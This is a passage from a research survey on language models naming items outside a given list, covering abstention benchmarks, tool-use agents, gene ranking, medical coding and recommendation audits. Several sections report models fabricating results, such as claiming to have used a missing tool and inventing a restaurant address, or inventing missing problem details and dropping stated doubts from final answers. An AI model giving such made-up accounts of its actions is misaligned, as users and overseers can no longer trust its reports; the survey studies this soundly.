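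These experiments are good evidence that models invent answers when they lack knowledge, but the models were not given a closed list of manga to choose from. Among the false items, the scoring did not distinguish real manga by someone else from titles that do not exist. Asking for 25 items also strongly encouraged invention, although false items still appeared when the researchers dropped the number. The researchers created uncertainty through their choice of questions but did not measure it in the model. They note that once a model has started to invent, it may give the invented words a high probability, so its output may not show its uncertainty.

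The later multiple-choice studies add a fixed set of answers and an explicit way to decline. Kim and Jung also check whether the model knew the answer beforehand. Their results show that a model can pick a wrong option even when it knows the answer. They don't show whether such a model would also name an item that isn't on the list, because testing that requires a task where the model writes the name itself.

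### Reasoning models and missing information

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether writing out a long chain of working before answering helps reasoning models notice that a question has no answer. It contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, unknown answers or missing details. For some of the mathematics and science questions, the researchers deleted the background and left only the final question, so that it could not be solved.

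In a comparison of two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which they were made, reasoning training reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average. The reasoning models often made up the missing details and then solved the completed problem. Allowing one of them, s1.1, more tokens for its reasoning improved its accuracy on answerable questions but left its abstention rate unchanged or lower. The final answers often omitted doubts that the models had expressed in their reasoning.

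Kirichenko and colleagues used a small language model to decide which replies counted as abstentions, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Its errors could distort small differences between models. Most of the questions came without a list of candidates, so a model that gave a definite reply had failed to abstain but had not named something outside a list. A system prompt that described when to decline increased abstention in both kinds of model.

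The result seems to conflict with the mathematics experiment, where writing out the working helped. When Kim and Jung told Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to answer without explanation, its wrong picks rose from 16.2% to 81.6%. The results probably differ because working through a complete mathematics problem produces an answer, which the model can check against the options to find that none match. Working can't supply a missing detail such as a patient's weight, so a model that continues has to make it up.

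### Inventing tools

Software agents provide a better test of outside names. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a weather service or a calculator, by writing the tool's name and inputs. The available tools form a closed candidate list, so a call to any other tool contains an outside name.

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, chose 296 tools and had GPT-4o write two requests for each. Both put the model in a situation where the tool it needed was missing:

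- **No tool.** The prompt supplied no tools, but the user asked for one by name. For example, the user asked the model to find a restaurant's address with a tool called get_restaurant_address. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, replied that it had used the tool and gave the address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA.
- **Distractor.** The prompt supplied one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The user described the task without naming the tool it required.

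The correct response in both conditions was to say that the needed tool was missing. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged whether each reply was a hallucination.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on artificial tasks that required several tools. The model attempted each task several times, writing out its reasoning before each tool call, and the training favoured the attempts that scored above average. Its score on new tasks of the same kind rose from 0.22 to 0.45, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 34.8% to 90.2% in the no-tool condition and from 54.7% to 100% in the distractor condition.

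A general decline in following instructions does not explain the rise in hallucination rates. The trained model's scores on two instruction-following tests fell by only 2.6 and 1.4 points, and its score on a separate test of tool use improved. Training on school mathematics problems, which involved no tools, also raised both hallucination rates. The accompanying measurements inside the network do not establish a cause.

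#### Whether reasoning is to blame

Yin and colleagues then trained the same model to call tools directly, without written reasoning, using the same tasks, reward and settings.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | No tool | Distractor | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

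The paper attributes the difference to the reasoning step. The comparison offers some support for this, but the version without reasoning also learned much less about using tools. Its score improved by 0.06, compared with 0.23 for the version with reasoning. Getting better at the task may have increased the hallucinations, with reasoning contributing only by improving performance. A fairer test would compare the two versions at the same score.

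The experiment does not rule out a simpler explanation. The training tasks could be solved with the tools supplied, and the school mathematics problems had answers too. A model that practises only on solvable tasks gets no reward for noticing that a task is impossible. If this explains the result, the reasoning itself might not be at fault, and adding impossible tasks to the training might fix the problem.

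Comparisons between existing models show the same direction but often a much smaller effect:

| Model without and with reasoning | No tool | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 62.5% to 96.3% | 99.7% to 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 4.1% to 5.4% | 36.2% to 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.1% to 8.8% | 46.6% to 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, Instruct and Thinking | 3.4% to 29.4% | 24.0% to 32.1% |
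| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8% to 17.6% | 33.8% to 42.6% |
| Kimi K2, Instruct and Thinking | 1.0% to 4.4% | 15.5% to 21.3% |

"Distilled" means trained to imitate a stronger model's output. With 296 requests, the no-tool increase for Qwen3-8B is about four replies, from 12 to 16. The rise to 90.2% therefore comes from one small model after one kind of training. Reasoning models in general went wrong more often than their counterparts, but many still refused most requests for missing tools.

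#### What the scores count

Neither score cleanly measures how often models name items outside the list. In the no-tool condition, the user's request already names the missing tool, so the model only has to accept that the tool exists, without inventing the name or recalling it from training. An invented address therefore looks more like agreement with a false premise than like naming a remembered gene that is not on the list.

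In the distractor condition, the score combines different errors. Sending a weather question to the calculator is a wrong pick, while calling a get_weather tool that nobody supplied is an outside name. The judge's instructions also count a made-up forecast as a hallucination, even though it names no tool. A score of 100% could mean that the trained model invented a tool every time, misused the supplied one every time, or did some of each.

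Using DeepSeek-R1 as the judge also adds some uncertainty. Yin and colleagues checked a subset of its decisions by hand and found that the vast majority agreed with human judgment, but they gave no figure. A program could have counted the unlisted names exactly by comparing each tool call with the list in the prompt.

#### Attempts to undo the effect

The researchers tried two remedies on the model with the 90.2% rate. One was a rule that it must not use any tool it had not been given, which reduced the no-tool rate to 87.5% and the distractor rate to 98.9%, with almost no loss of performance.

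Preference training worked better. When the tool a request needed was missing, the researchers trained the model to prefer an honest refusal over a reply that made up the tool and its output. When the right tool was available, they trained it to prefer using the tool over refusing, so that it would not learn to refuse everything. The rates fell to 55.8% and 71.4%, but the score on tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

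Yin and colleagues call this an unavoidable trade-off between reliability and capability, but two remedies tested on one model are not enough to show that it is unavoidable. After preference training, the model was still better at tool tasks than the original, which scored 0.22, and it still hallucinated more than the original, whose rates were 34.8% and 54.7%. Other training methods might keep more of the gain.

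### From wrong picks to outside names

Removing the right answer from the list can leave a model either uncertain or confident. A model that cannot produce the answer may be unsure which of the remaining options to choose, while one that produces it reliably may still be quite certain of it after it is removed. An experiment that only removes the answer mixes these two cases, which could lead to names that are not on the list for opposite reasons.

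To separate the two effects, researchers would need to vary whether the model can identify the right gene independently of whether that gene is on the list. They could give vague symptoms with the right gene on the list, and unmistakable symptoms with the right gene removed. The model would have to write gene symbols, the prompt would have to avoid mentioning the missing gene, and a program would have to compare every reply with the list. None of the experiments above does all of this.

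Strong evidence shows that models often pick a listed option when none is right. They do this more often when they don't know the answer, but knowing it does not prevent the error. In mathematics, about 85% of GPT-5-mini's wrong picks came from questions it had solved in all three attempts, so its errors there did not happen mostly under uncertainty.

For outside names, the evidence for the uncertainty claim is indirect. Ivgi and colleagues show that models invent answers when their knowledge runs out, but those models were not given a list. Yin and colleagues show that models accept or invent unavailable tools, but they did not measure uncertainty. Because their requests were the same before and after training, the rise to 90.2% must come from a change in the model, not from harder questions. GPT-5-mini's sum of 1.58198 suggests that the opposite of the uncertainty claim may sometimes be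 true. If the prompt had asked for a number instead of a letter, the model's most likely outside answer would have been that sum, which it had calculated correctly.

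## Genes and medical codes: measured rates with and without a list

In gene ranking and medical coding, models usually write out the gene symbol or code number, so researchers can count those that are not on the list. They have measured rates from zero to 55%, and much of the difference depends on whether the prompt contained the list.

### Unlisted genes in a ranking

Kafkas and colleagues mixed the causal gene in each case with 4, 24, 49, 74 or 99 others chosen at random. Fifty cases came from GPCards, a database that describes symptoms in ordinary words. Another 100 came from ClinVar and 500 from PAVS, a database of patients in Saudi Arabia, and both sets used symptom terms from a standard vocabulary. Each case appeared at all five list lengths, which gave 250, 500 and 2,500 answers per prompt for the three databases respectively. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the openly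 available Falcon 180B. All three date from 2023, so their rates are out of date.

The researchers compared two prompts. In the plain one, they gave the symptoms and asked for a ranking. In the longer one, they told the model to act as an automated ranking system, explained what evidence to weigh, forbade genes the user had not supplied, and included one example answer. The table shows the share of answers with at least one unlisted gene and the share with at least one listed gene missing.

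| Model and cases | Unlisted gene, plain prompt | Unlisted gene, longer prompt | Gene missing, plain prompt | Gene missing, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPCards | 0.8% | 3.6% | 42.0% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4, ClinVar | 1.6% | 2.8% | 15.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, PAVS | 1.8% | 3.7% | 14.5% | 24.7% |
| GPT-3.5, GPCards | 0.8% | 30.4% | 56.8% | 46.4% |
| Falcon 180B, GPCards | 6.8% | 30.8% | 44.0% | 12.0% |

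The prompt that forbade unlisted genes produced more of them in every row. With GPT-3.5, the number of answers containing an unlisted gene rose from 2 to 76 out of 250. The article doesn't explain the increase, and the figures can't isolate a cause because the two prompts differ in too many ways.

The example in the prompt may be one cause. Its sample answer ranks "Gene1", "Gene2" and "Gene3", and a model that copied these placeholders would have added three invented names. The example also has a place for a gene list, and if the researchers filled it with real genes, a model could have confused that list with the patient's. The instruction to consider gene functions and animal studies may also have made the model more likely to name related genes. Seeing the added names would help identify the cause, since placeholders would suggest copying and well-known genes that fit the symptoms would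 suggest recall from training.

The longer prompt was otherwise often better. On the 100-gene lists from PAVS, it raised the share of answers with the causal gene in the top ten from 77.2% to 84.8%, but it also doubled the share of answers with an unlisted gene across all list lengths in the same data. A developer who chose between the prompts by accuracy alone would have picked the one that named unlisted genes more often.

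Kafkas and colleagues suggest that standard symptom terms make hallucinations less likely than free text does. Their figures support this only for missing genes under the plain prompt, where GPT-4's rate was 42% on the free-text cases and about 15% on the standard-term cases. Under the longer prompt, standard terms were associated with more missing genes. For unlisted genes, neither format had a clear advantage.

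Missing genes were usually far more common than unlisted ones, and they can do more harm because a program can delete an unlisted gene but can't restore a missing one to its proper place in the ranking. In a smaller trial with GPT-3.5 and ten-gene lists, the causal gene was missing from 4 of 50 answers under one plain prompt and from 9 under another, though some of those answers may have been refusals to rank anything.

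These results provide little evidence about whether uncertainty leads models to name unlisted genes. GPT-4 ranked the causal gene first in 93 to 98% of the five-gene lists but only 56 to 70% of the 100-gene lists, so the longer lists were clearly harder. But the published rates of unlisted genes combine all list lengths, so they do not show whether the harder lists led to more unlisted genes.

A model can also confuse a listed gene with a related one. When Kafkas and colleagues gave GPT-4 the candidate genes of 32 families with undiagnosed diseases, it linked the candidate MYH4 to deafness, a known effect of MYH14. It also described a "TOR3A syndrome" that does not exist, although the similarly named TOR1A causes a movement disorder. Such a mistake can push the wrong gene up the ranking without adding a gene from outside the list.

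### Codes written from memory

Unlike a gene list, SNOMED CT is too large to fit easily into a prompt. This clinical vocabulary gives a number to each of several hundred thousand diseases, findings, procedures and body parts. Hospitals use the numbers so that computers can process what doctors write.

Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, tested how well GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could assign these codes to phrases in 68 hospital discharge summaries. They used four settings:

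- **End-to-end.** The model found the medical phrases, gave each one's exact position in characters, and wrote its code.
- **Mention.** The model found the phrases and wrote their codes, but identified each phrase by its wording and by whether it was the first, second or later occurrence.
- **Supplied phrases.** The researchers marked the phrases, and the model only had to write the codes.
- **Five candidates.** The model found the phrases, a search program proposed five SNOMED CT concepts for each, and the model chose among them.

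A program then checked whether each code existed in the March 2025 US release. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of all codes written that did not exist, and the second is the same share with each distinct code counted once.

| Setting | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 12.2%, 19.5% | 13.6%, 42.2% | 18.8%, 55.0% |
| Mention | 13.6%, 28.3% | 10.9%, 24.9% | 17.8%, 34.5% |
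| Supplied phrases | 14.3%, 38.2% | 13.6%, 34.5% | 19.3%, 52.5% |
| Five candidates | 0%, 0% | 0.003%, 0.02% | 0.003%, 0.02% |

The rate of invented codes can differ greatly depending on whether it counts every code written or only distinct codes. Suppose a model writes one real code 90 times and ten invented codes once each. Then 10% of all the codes it wrote are invented, but 91% of its distinct codes are (10 of 11). Born and colleagues summarise their results as 20 to 55% of generated codes, but that is the range for distinct codes. Of all the codes the models wrote without a list of candidates, 11 to 19% did not exist.

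#### What the models made up

The last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit, which a computer calculates from the others to catch typing errors. According to the paper's tables, at least 96% of the distinct nonexistent codes broke the format rules, mostly because the check digit was wrong, so they could never have been real codes. The paper's conclusion gives the figure as about a third, which does not match the tables. Random digits would pass the check about one time in ten. The nonexistent codes passed less often than that, which may mean that many of them were real codes with a digit or two wrong.

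Some of the codes outside the list were real. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with codes from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests and measurements. For MCV, the average size of a patient's red blood cells, it once gave 787-2, which is the right code in LOINC but does not exist in SNOMED CT. It also gave MCV the LOINC code for the maximum size of a tumour. About 4% of the distinct codes from each model were retired SNOMED CT codes. The table does not count these retired codes as nonexistent.

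Models seem to reproduce medical terms more accurately than the numbers attached to them. In *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave models 27 photographs of patients with rare diseases. They asked the models to describe the visible signs using terms and their numbers from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of more than 18,000 terms, but did not include a list in the prompt. GPT-4o made up 34% of its 117 terms and gave a wrong number for 57%. For the larger of two Llama models, the figures were 32% and 82%. The models are old and the sample is small, and some of the wrong numbers may belong to other terms in the vocabulary.

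Even so, the suggestions helped people who could check them. Ten junior doctors who received GPT-4o's terms and looked them up on the vocabulary's Chinese website described 67% of the images correctly, compared with 20% for ten others who used only the website and 48% for GPT-4o alone.

#### Whether uncertainty explains the invented codes

In the supplied-phrases setting, Born and colleagues found that models invented codes only slightly more often for rare or highly specific concepts. These concepts should be affected most if models invent codes mainly when they are uncertain. The correlation between how common a concept was in 100,000 discharge summaries and how often models invented a code for it was −0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation with specificity, measured by the concept's depth in SNOMED CT's hierarchy, averaged 0.09. Rarity therefore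 accounts for about 0.15% of the variation and specificity for about 0.8% (the squares of the correlations). The frequency of the phrase itself, as opposed to the concept, made no detectable difference.

These figures count against a simple version of the uncertainty claim, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. The median concept appeared only two or three times in the annotated summaries, so the measured rate of invention for a single concept is mostly noise, which pulls any correlation towards zero. A few very common concepts can also dominate a linear correlation. Most importantly, a concept's frequency in hospital notes is only an indirect measure of a model's uncertainty about that concept's code.

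The phrases that most often led to invented codes were mostly short abbreviations, many of them for routine blood tests, such as MCV, MCH and RDW. The models probably know what these abbreviations mean, since the tests are common and GPT-5.2 gave the correct LOINC code for MCV. But they lack the SNOMED CT numbers, which nobody could work out from the meaning of the terms. Kalai and Vempala's theory concerns arbitrary facts of this kind. A model could therefore be certain about the blood test but uncertain about the digits, which suggests that confidence about a term is a poor stand-in for confidence about its code. Born and colleagues did not measure confidence in the digits, so their results don't show whether the models were uncertain about them.

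The lack of a correct code was not the main cause either. For each model and setting, the researchers took the 100 phrases with the highest rates of invented codes and checked whether the same wording had a code anywhere in the reference data. In the end-to-end and mention settings, 50 to 81% did. The true share with a valid code is probably higher, because the reference data leaves out medicines such as the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, which was among GPT-5.2's five worst phrases in one setting.

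One comparison does fit the idea that uncertainty plays some part. In the mention setting, a model could skip a phrase it could not code, but with supplied phrases it had to write a number for every one. All three models produced a higher share of nonexistent codes with supplied phrases, though only by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. The supplied phrases were not the same set the models would have found themselves, so other differences could also explain the increase.

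### Adding a short list

In the five-candidate setting, the model first extracted the phrases without coding them. The search program turned each phrase into a row of numbers that represents its meaning, compared it with the rows for SNOMED CT's official concept names, and returned the five closest matches. The model then received the summary, the phrases and the candidates, and chose one code for each phrase or wrote nine zeros if none was suitable.

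This almost eliminated invented codes. GPT-5.2 wrote none and the two Claude models wrote one each, out of roughly 30,000 codes per model, a total inferred from the published rate. The option to write nine zeros does not explain the improvement, because the end-to-end prompt also offered it and 12 to 19% of the codes in that setting did not exist. Retired codes also fell, from about 4% of distinct codes to about 0.6%. The remaining retired codes may have come from the search program's index.

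De Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as medical code selectors*, tested 33 models on a smaller vocabulary, the International Classification of Primary Care (ICPC-2), which has about 1,300 codes, such as A03 for fever. The researchers used 437 Brazilian Portuguese expressions that people had typed into a search engine for these codes. For each expression, the engine searched 73,563 labelled terms and returned the closest 10, 20, 50 or 100, or 200 for some models. The researchers then gave each model the expression and the results, and asked for one code, or an empty answer if no result was good enough.

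Most models produced almost no invalid codes. This is a weaker test than with SNOMED CT, because an ICPC-2 code is only a letter and two digits. That allows just 2,600 combinations, so a made-up code has a fair chance of being real. Most models also passed a stricter check, which was whether their code appeared in the search results.

*Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025), an earlier version of the study, credited the search results with removing the invented codes. In the journal version, the researchers call this a hypothesis they did not test. The change was justified because their only run without search results used a single model, GPT-4o. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.43 in that run. The earlier version reports a score of 0.76 to 0.81 with the search results in the prompt, while the journal version describes a somewhat smaller gain.

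The exceptions were mostly models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, which had trouble with the format, with long lists and with invented codes. Llama-3.2-1B followed the required format in only 1.5% of its answers. Asked to code a stroke, it wrote the correct code, K90, but put it inside the opening tag, so a matcher that reads only the text between the tags would find an empty answer. For deafness, it wrote an essay claiming that conductive deafness affects a person's ability to drive, apparently because the Portuguese word "condução" can mean conduction or driving. Another model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.51 with ten search results but 0.13 with 100. Large models showed no such decline, and several did slightly better with longer lists.

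In both studies, capable models rarely invented a code when the prompt contained a short list of real ones. In gene ranking, GPT-4 added an unlisted gene to 1 to 4% of its answers even though the prompt contained the whole list. This does not mean that genes are harder than codes, because the two tasks were tested under different conditions. The gene models were at least two years older than those in the SNOMED CT study, and a gene answer could contain 100 names and counted as an error if any of them was unlisted.

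### From invented codes to wrong picks

A list that removes invented codes may leave accuracy unchanged. Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, gave GPT-5 the surgeons' reports on 100 operations to remove meningiomas, tumours of the membranes around the brain. The model had to write the codes that German hospitals use for billing. The researchers repeated the test with different files attached:

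| Material supplied | Reports coded correctly | Hallucinations in 100 reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 105 |
| Official catalogue of codes | 44% | 51 |
| Phrases from earlier reports, with their codes | 70% | 2 |
| Rules for choosing the most common codes | 79% | 8 |
| All three files | 86% | 6 |

The 662-page catalogue halved hallucinations but did not raise the share of reports coded correctly. The rules and sample phrases helped much more. Both gave the model a short list of likely codes as well as advice on when each applied, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from having fewer codes to consider.

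The hallucination count combines codes that do not exist with real codes that GPT-5 applied to the wrong content, so it does not measure how often the model named codes outside the list. Across all five versions, the figures imply about 94 nonexistent codes and 78 misused ones. The study covers one kind of operation at one hospital, which supplied both the sample phrases and the test reports. Its figures for the first two versions contain an error, since the 44 correct and 66 incorrect reports add up to 110 rather than 100.

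#### A fall in accuracy that may not be real

In the SNOMED CT study, accuracy appeared to fall sharply when the models received candidates. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the reference answers it finds. Born and colleagues also report an overlap score. For each concept, it compares the characters the model labelled with those labelled in the reference. The score is then averaged across concepts, so rare concepts count as much as common ones.

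| Model | F1, mention setting | F1, five candidates | Overlap, mention setting | Overlap, five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 55.4% | 18.7% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 22.6% | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1% | 22.1% | 4.8% | 14.1% |

With the candidates, F1 fell by half or more in every model, while the overlap score improved by more than half. Born and colleagues conclude that retrieval reduces invention but severely limits recall, which follows only if F1 is the better measure of whether the candidates helped.

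The fall in F1 may compare two different tasks. In the mention setting, where the model had to find the phrases as well as code them, Claude Opus had a recall of 55.3%. When the researchers supplied the phrases, it gave the right code for only 45.3% of them. The figures for GPT-5.2 were 45.0% and 29.8%. A model should not do better when it also has to find the phrases. One possible explanation is that the mention scores gave credit for finding a phrase even if its code was wrong. The researchers do describe low recall in that setting as a failure to find mentions. If so, the rise in overlap is better evidence of the candidates' effect than the fall in F1.

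If the fall is real, either the search or the model's choice could have caused it. The search program compared the phrase alone, without the sentence around it, with full official names. An abbreviation like "Plt" does not look much like the name of a platelet test, so the right concept may often have been missing from the five candidates. The model may also have chosen badly when the right concept was there. The researchers did not report how often the candidates included the right one, so their results cannot separate the two causes. They did not tune the search because their aim was to study invented codes, and a better search might have given a different result.

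Precision in the five-candidate setting was 16 to 20%. Since almost none of the codes were invented, the other 80% or so must have been wrong picks, retired codes, or codes for phrases that the reference leaves unlabelled. The last group could be large, because the models were prompted to code medicines, which the reference excludes.

The reference labels are also biased toward the researchers' own system. All seven researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells medical coding software. They used this software to add labels to the test summaries, had Claude Haiku 4.5 remove the 13% it judged wrong, and combined the rest with the original human labels. The company's system scored 89.9% against the combined labels. Born and colleagues acknowledge the bias and say this score is not a fair comparison. KIRI, an independent program that looks up phrases in a dictionary and cannot invent codes, scored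 77.6% after training on the revised labels.

This bias affects the accuracy scores but not the main finding about invented codes, because whether a code exists depends on the official SNOMED CT release, not on the labels the company's software produced.

#### Sorting the wrong picks

The primary-care study gives a clearer account of what goes wrong once models stop inventing codes. De Almeida and colleagues divided the answers that they counted as false positives into three groups:

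| Situation | Share of false positives |
|---|---|
| The search results included a relevant code, but the model chose another | 49% |
| The expression was too vague for any code, but the model chose one | 35% |
| A relevant code existed but was not in the results, and the model chose another | 16% |

In just over half of these cases, the search results contained no right answer, so the model should have left the answer empty. For example, the word "inguinal", which refers to the groin, is too vague to code, but the smallest model picked the code for groin pain. Larger models had the same difficulty, much like the models that picked a wrong option in multiple-choice tests with no right answer.

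GPT-4o abstained more readily than Llama-3-70B. With ten search results, 82% of the codes GPT-4o chose were right, compared with 70% for Llama, partly because GPT-4o left more answers empty. Many of those empty answers were for cases where the results did contain a relevant code. GPT-4o's recall was 0.72, compared with 0.97 for Llama, because recall in this study falls only when a model gives an empty answer although a relevant code was available. Llama had the higher F1 score (0.82 to 0.77), so a hospital that ranked models by F1 would prefer Llama even though it chose more wrong codes.

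A longer list helped little. The search found no relevant code for 16% of the expressions when it returned ten results, and for 13% when it returned 200. Counting only the expressions for which the search found a relevant code raised F1 by at most about 4%. Always taking the first search result, without a language model, scored 0.80, and the best language models reached 0.87.

Some of the wrong picks may have been defensible. For "uso de droga" (drug use), the reference listed only one of two plausible codes, and after reading DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the researchers decided that the reference was mistaken. For irregular use of a prescribed medicine, human coders had chosen a general code for risk factors, but nothing in the search engine's vocabulary linked that code to the expression. The researchers ran each model only once and did not test whether the order of the results affected the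 choice.

#### Counting the losses at each step

To find out whether retrieval or selection causes wrong answers, researchers need to record the step at which the right answer is lost. Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026) did this for job descriptions in *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They did not report how often the model named items outside its list, but they used a method that the SNOMED CT study lacks.

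The system assigned 36,062 short descriptions to the 390 detailed occupations in an international classification. For each description, a search program retrieved 30 candidates, and a small language model (Qwen3-14B) reduced them to five and then chose one. The system repeated the last two steps five times and took the most common answer.

| Stage | Right code still available or chosen | Lost at this stage |
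|---|---|---|
| 30 retrieved candidates | 87.8% | 12.2 points |
| Five candidates after the model's first selection | 69.4% | 18.4 points |
| Final choice | 42.6% | 26.8 points |

About four fifths of the errors arose after the search had found the right code, so a perfect search could have prevented only a minority of them. Having the model cut the 30 candidates to five did help, since the search program's own top five contained the right code in only 65.1% of cases. The final accuracy also looks better when compared with human coding, because separate coding centres working on the same data agreed on the detailed code for only 51 to 56% of jobs.

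In many of its errors, the system chose a neighbouring occupation. It gave the right code to only 2.3% of the jobs that human coders had classed as bookkeepers, and put 55.5% of them under accounting and bookkeeping clerks. The two groups do very similar work and differ mainly in skill level, which a description of a few words often leaves out.

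## Audits of recommendation systems, and the problem of counting

If a language model recommends a product that an online shop doesn't stock, the recommendation fails, even if the product exists and would have suited the customer. This makes recommendation a cleaner test than diagnosis, where a gene missing from the prompt may still be the cause of the disease. Researchers can also compare catalogues of famous items with catalogues of obscure ones. The hard part is counting the failed recommendations, because a model can write the same product's name in many ways.

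### What the models were shown

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Utility*, showed each model a user's past choices and 20 candidate titles. One was the item the user had chosen next, and the other 19 were random items from the same dataset. They did this for 1,000 users from each of four datasets: beauty products and sports goods from Amazon, films from the rating site MovieLens, and musicians from the music service LastFM. The table shows the share of recommended titles that their program could not match to a real item.

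| Model | Beauty products | Sports goods | Films | Musicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 12.0% | 20.2% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.4% | 4.6% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.9% | 0.6% | 6.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

These models are old, and the rates do not quite measure how often they named items outside the list of 20. The program checked each title against the whole dataset, which for films meant 3,416 titles, so it accepted any film that was in the dataset, even if it was not among the 20 candidates.

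The program could also reject correct picks. It ignored differences in capital letters, spaces and symbols, but nothing else. Jiang and colleagues report that the models often left out part of a title, merged several titles or got a detail such as a bottle's capacity wrong. A shortened title may still refer to a product on the list.

A further test on the film data suggests that many of the unmatched titles were copying errors rather than films recalled from training. The researchers replaced each unmatched title with the most similar real one and scored the answers again. The share of users whose next film was among Claude 3 Haiku's five recommendations rose from 62.0% to 67.7%. If each of the 1,000 users received five titles, which fits the published rates, about 329 of Claude's titles had no match, and about 57 of those became the right film when replaced. That is 17%, compared with 13%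 of the titles that matched at once. For Mistral, the same calculation gives 7% for unmatched titles and 8% for matched ones. The unmatched titles were right about as often as the others, as we would expect if many of them were listed films written in a different form.

Most of the models also tended to choose titles near the top of the list, so they were less likely to recommend the right item when it came further down. Counting names from outside the list would not detect this error.

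#### A range of numbers instead of a list

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SRBench*, also report outside rates, but they gave their models no list of candidates. The models were given descriptions and ID numbers of the user's past items and told to produce the IDs of the items the user would probably choose next. They were also told that every ID had to be a whole number between 1 and the size of the catalogue. For Yelp, a site where people review local businesses, the models had to choose among 150,346 numbers without being told what most of them stood for.

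An ID counted as a hallucination if it did not exist in the dataset. Assuming the numbering has no gaps, any number within the stated range would pass, even one picked at random. The rates therefore measure how well models keep to a numerical limit, which is much easier than remembering what a shop sells.

Most of them managed it. With full histories, GPT-4.1 wrote nonexistent IDs at most 0.15% of the time on any of the three datasets, and DeepSeek-V3 at most 0.25%. Grok-3 ranged from 0.6% to 2.4%. The two large exceptions were GLM-3-turbo, at 10.9% on beauty products, and Claude Sonnet 4, at 17.5% on Yelp. When the researchers cut the histories to five items, Claude's rate on Yelp fell to 0.06%. (The paper's text attributes the 17.5% to the short histories, but its table lists it under the full ones.)

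Li and colleagues do not explain Claude's high rate. The program that read the answers may have contributed, since it treated the numbers in a reply as item IDs. If Claude sometimes added an explanation, the program could have counted a stray number in it as a nonexistent business. The researchers checked 1,000 replies by hand and found that the program had misread only five, but all 1,000 came from GPT-4.1.

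#### When the list leaves out the right film

*Retrieval, Scoring, and Decoding Shape Performance and Stability in LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,025 conversations about films. It gave the models no list, a list of 250 or more candidates, or the whole catalogue of 6,924 titles. It does not report how often the models named films outside the list, but its scores show how much a model's performance can drop when it keeps to a list.

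Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for correct films near the top of the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.293 with no list, 0.150 with 250 candidates and 0.264 with the whole catalogue. The search program that chose the 250 candidates found only 28.8% of the correct films, so even a perfect choice among them would have scored 0.317. When the researchers used a different search method that found 48.6%, Claude's score with 250 candidates rose to 0.228.

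The scoring rule also changed between the tests. Without a list, any film in the catalogue could earn credit. With a list, a film outside it earned none, even if it was in the catalogue and was the one the user wanted. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that their comparison can't separate the effect of the list from the effect of the rule. They ask researchers to state in future studies how they score names that are off the list or that they cannot match.

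### Four models and three catalogues

Ravikumar measured how often four models name items outside a catalogue they cannot see. The models were Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. At temperature 0, each model recommended ten titles to about 300 users of each catalogue, or roughly 3,000 titles per model and catalogue. The table shows the share of titles outside the catalogue.

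| Model | Films (MovieLens) | Local businesses (Yelp) | Toys and games (Amazon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 2.0% | 11.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6% | 12.9% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 50.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.7% | 38.7% | 61.0% |

Ravikumar hypothesises that the models had memorised the film titles. Web pages of all kinds repeat the titles of well-known films, whereas the name of a typical toy seldom appears outside shopping sites. A model would then reproduce the titles it had seen often and make up the rest.

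Ravikumar provides further, indirect evidence for this. The study divided users by the popularity of the toy they chose next, not by the popularity of the toys the model named. When the user's next toy was popular, 52.1% of Mistral's recommendations were in the catalogue, against 28.2% when it was obscure. Claude's figures were 50.0% and 40.0%.

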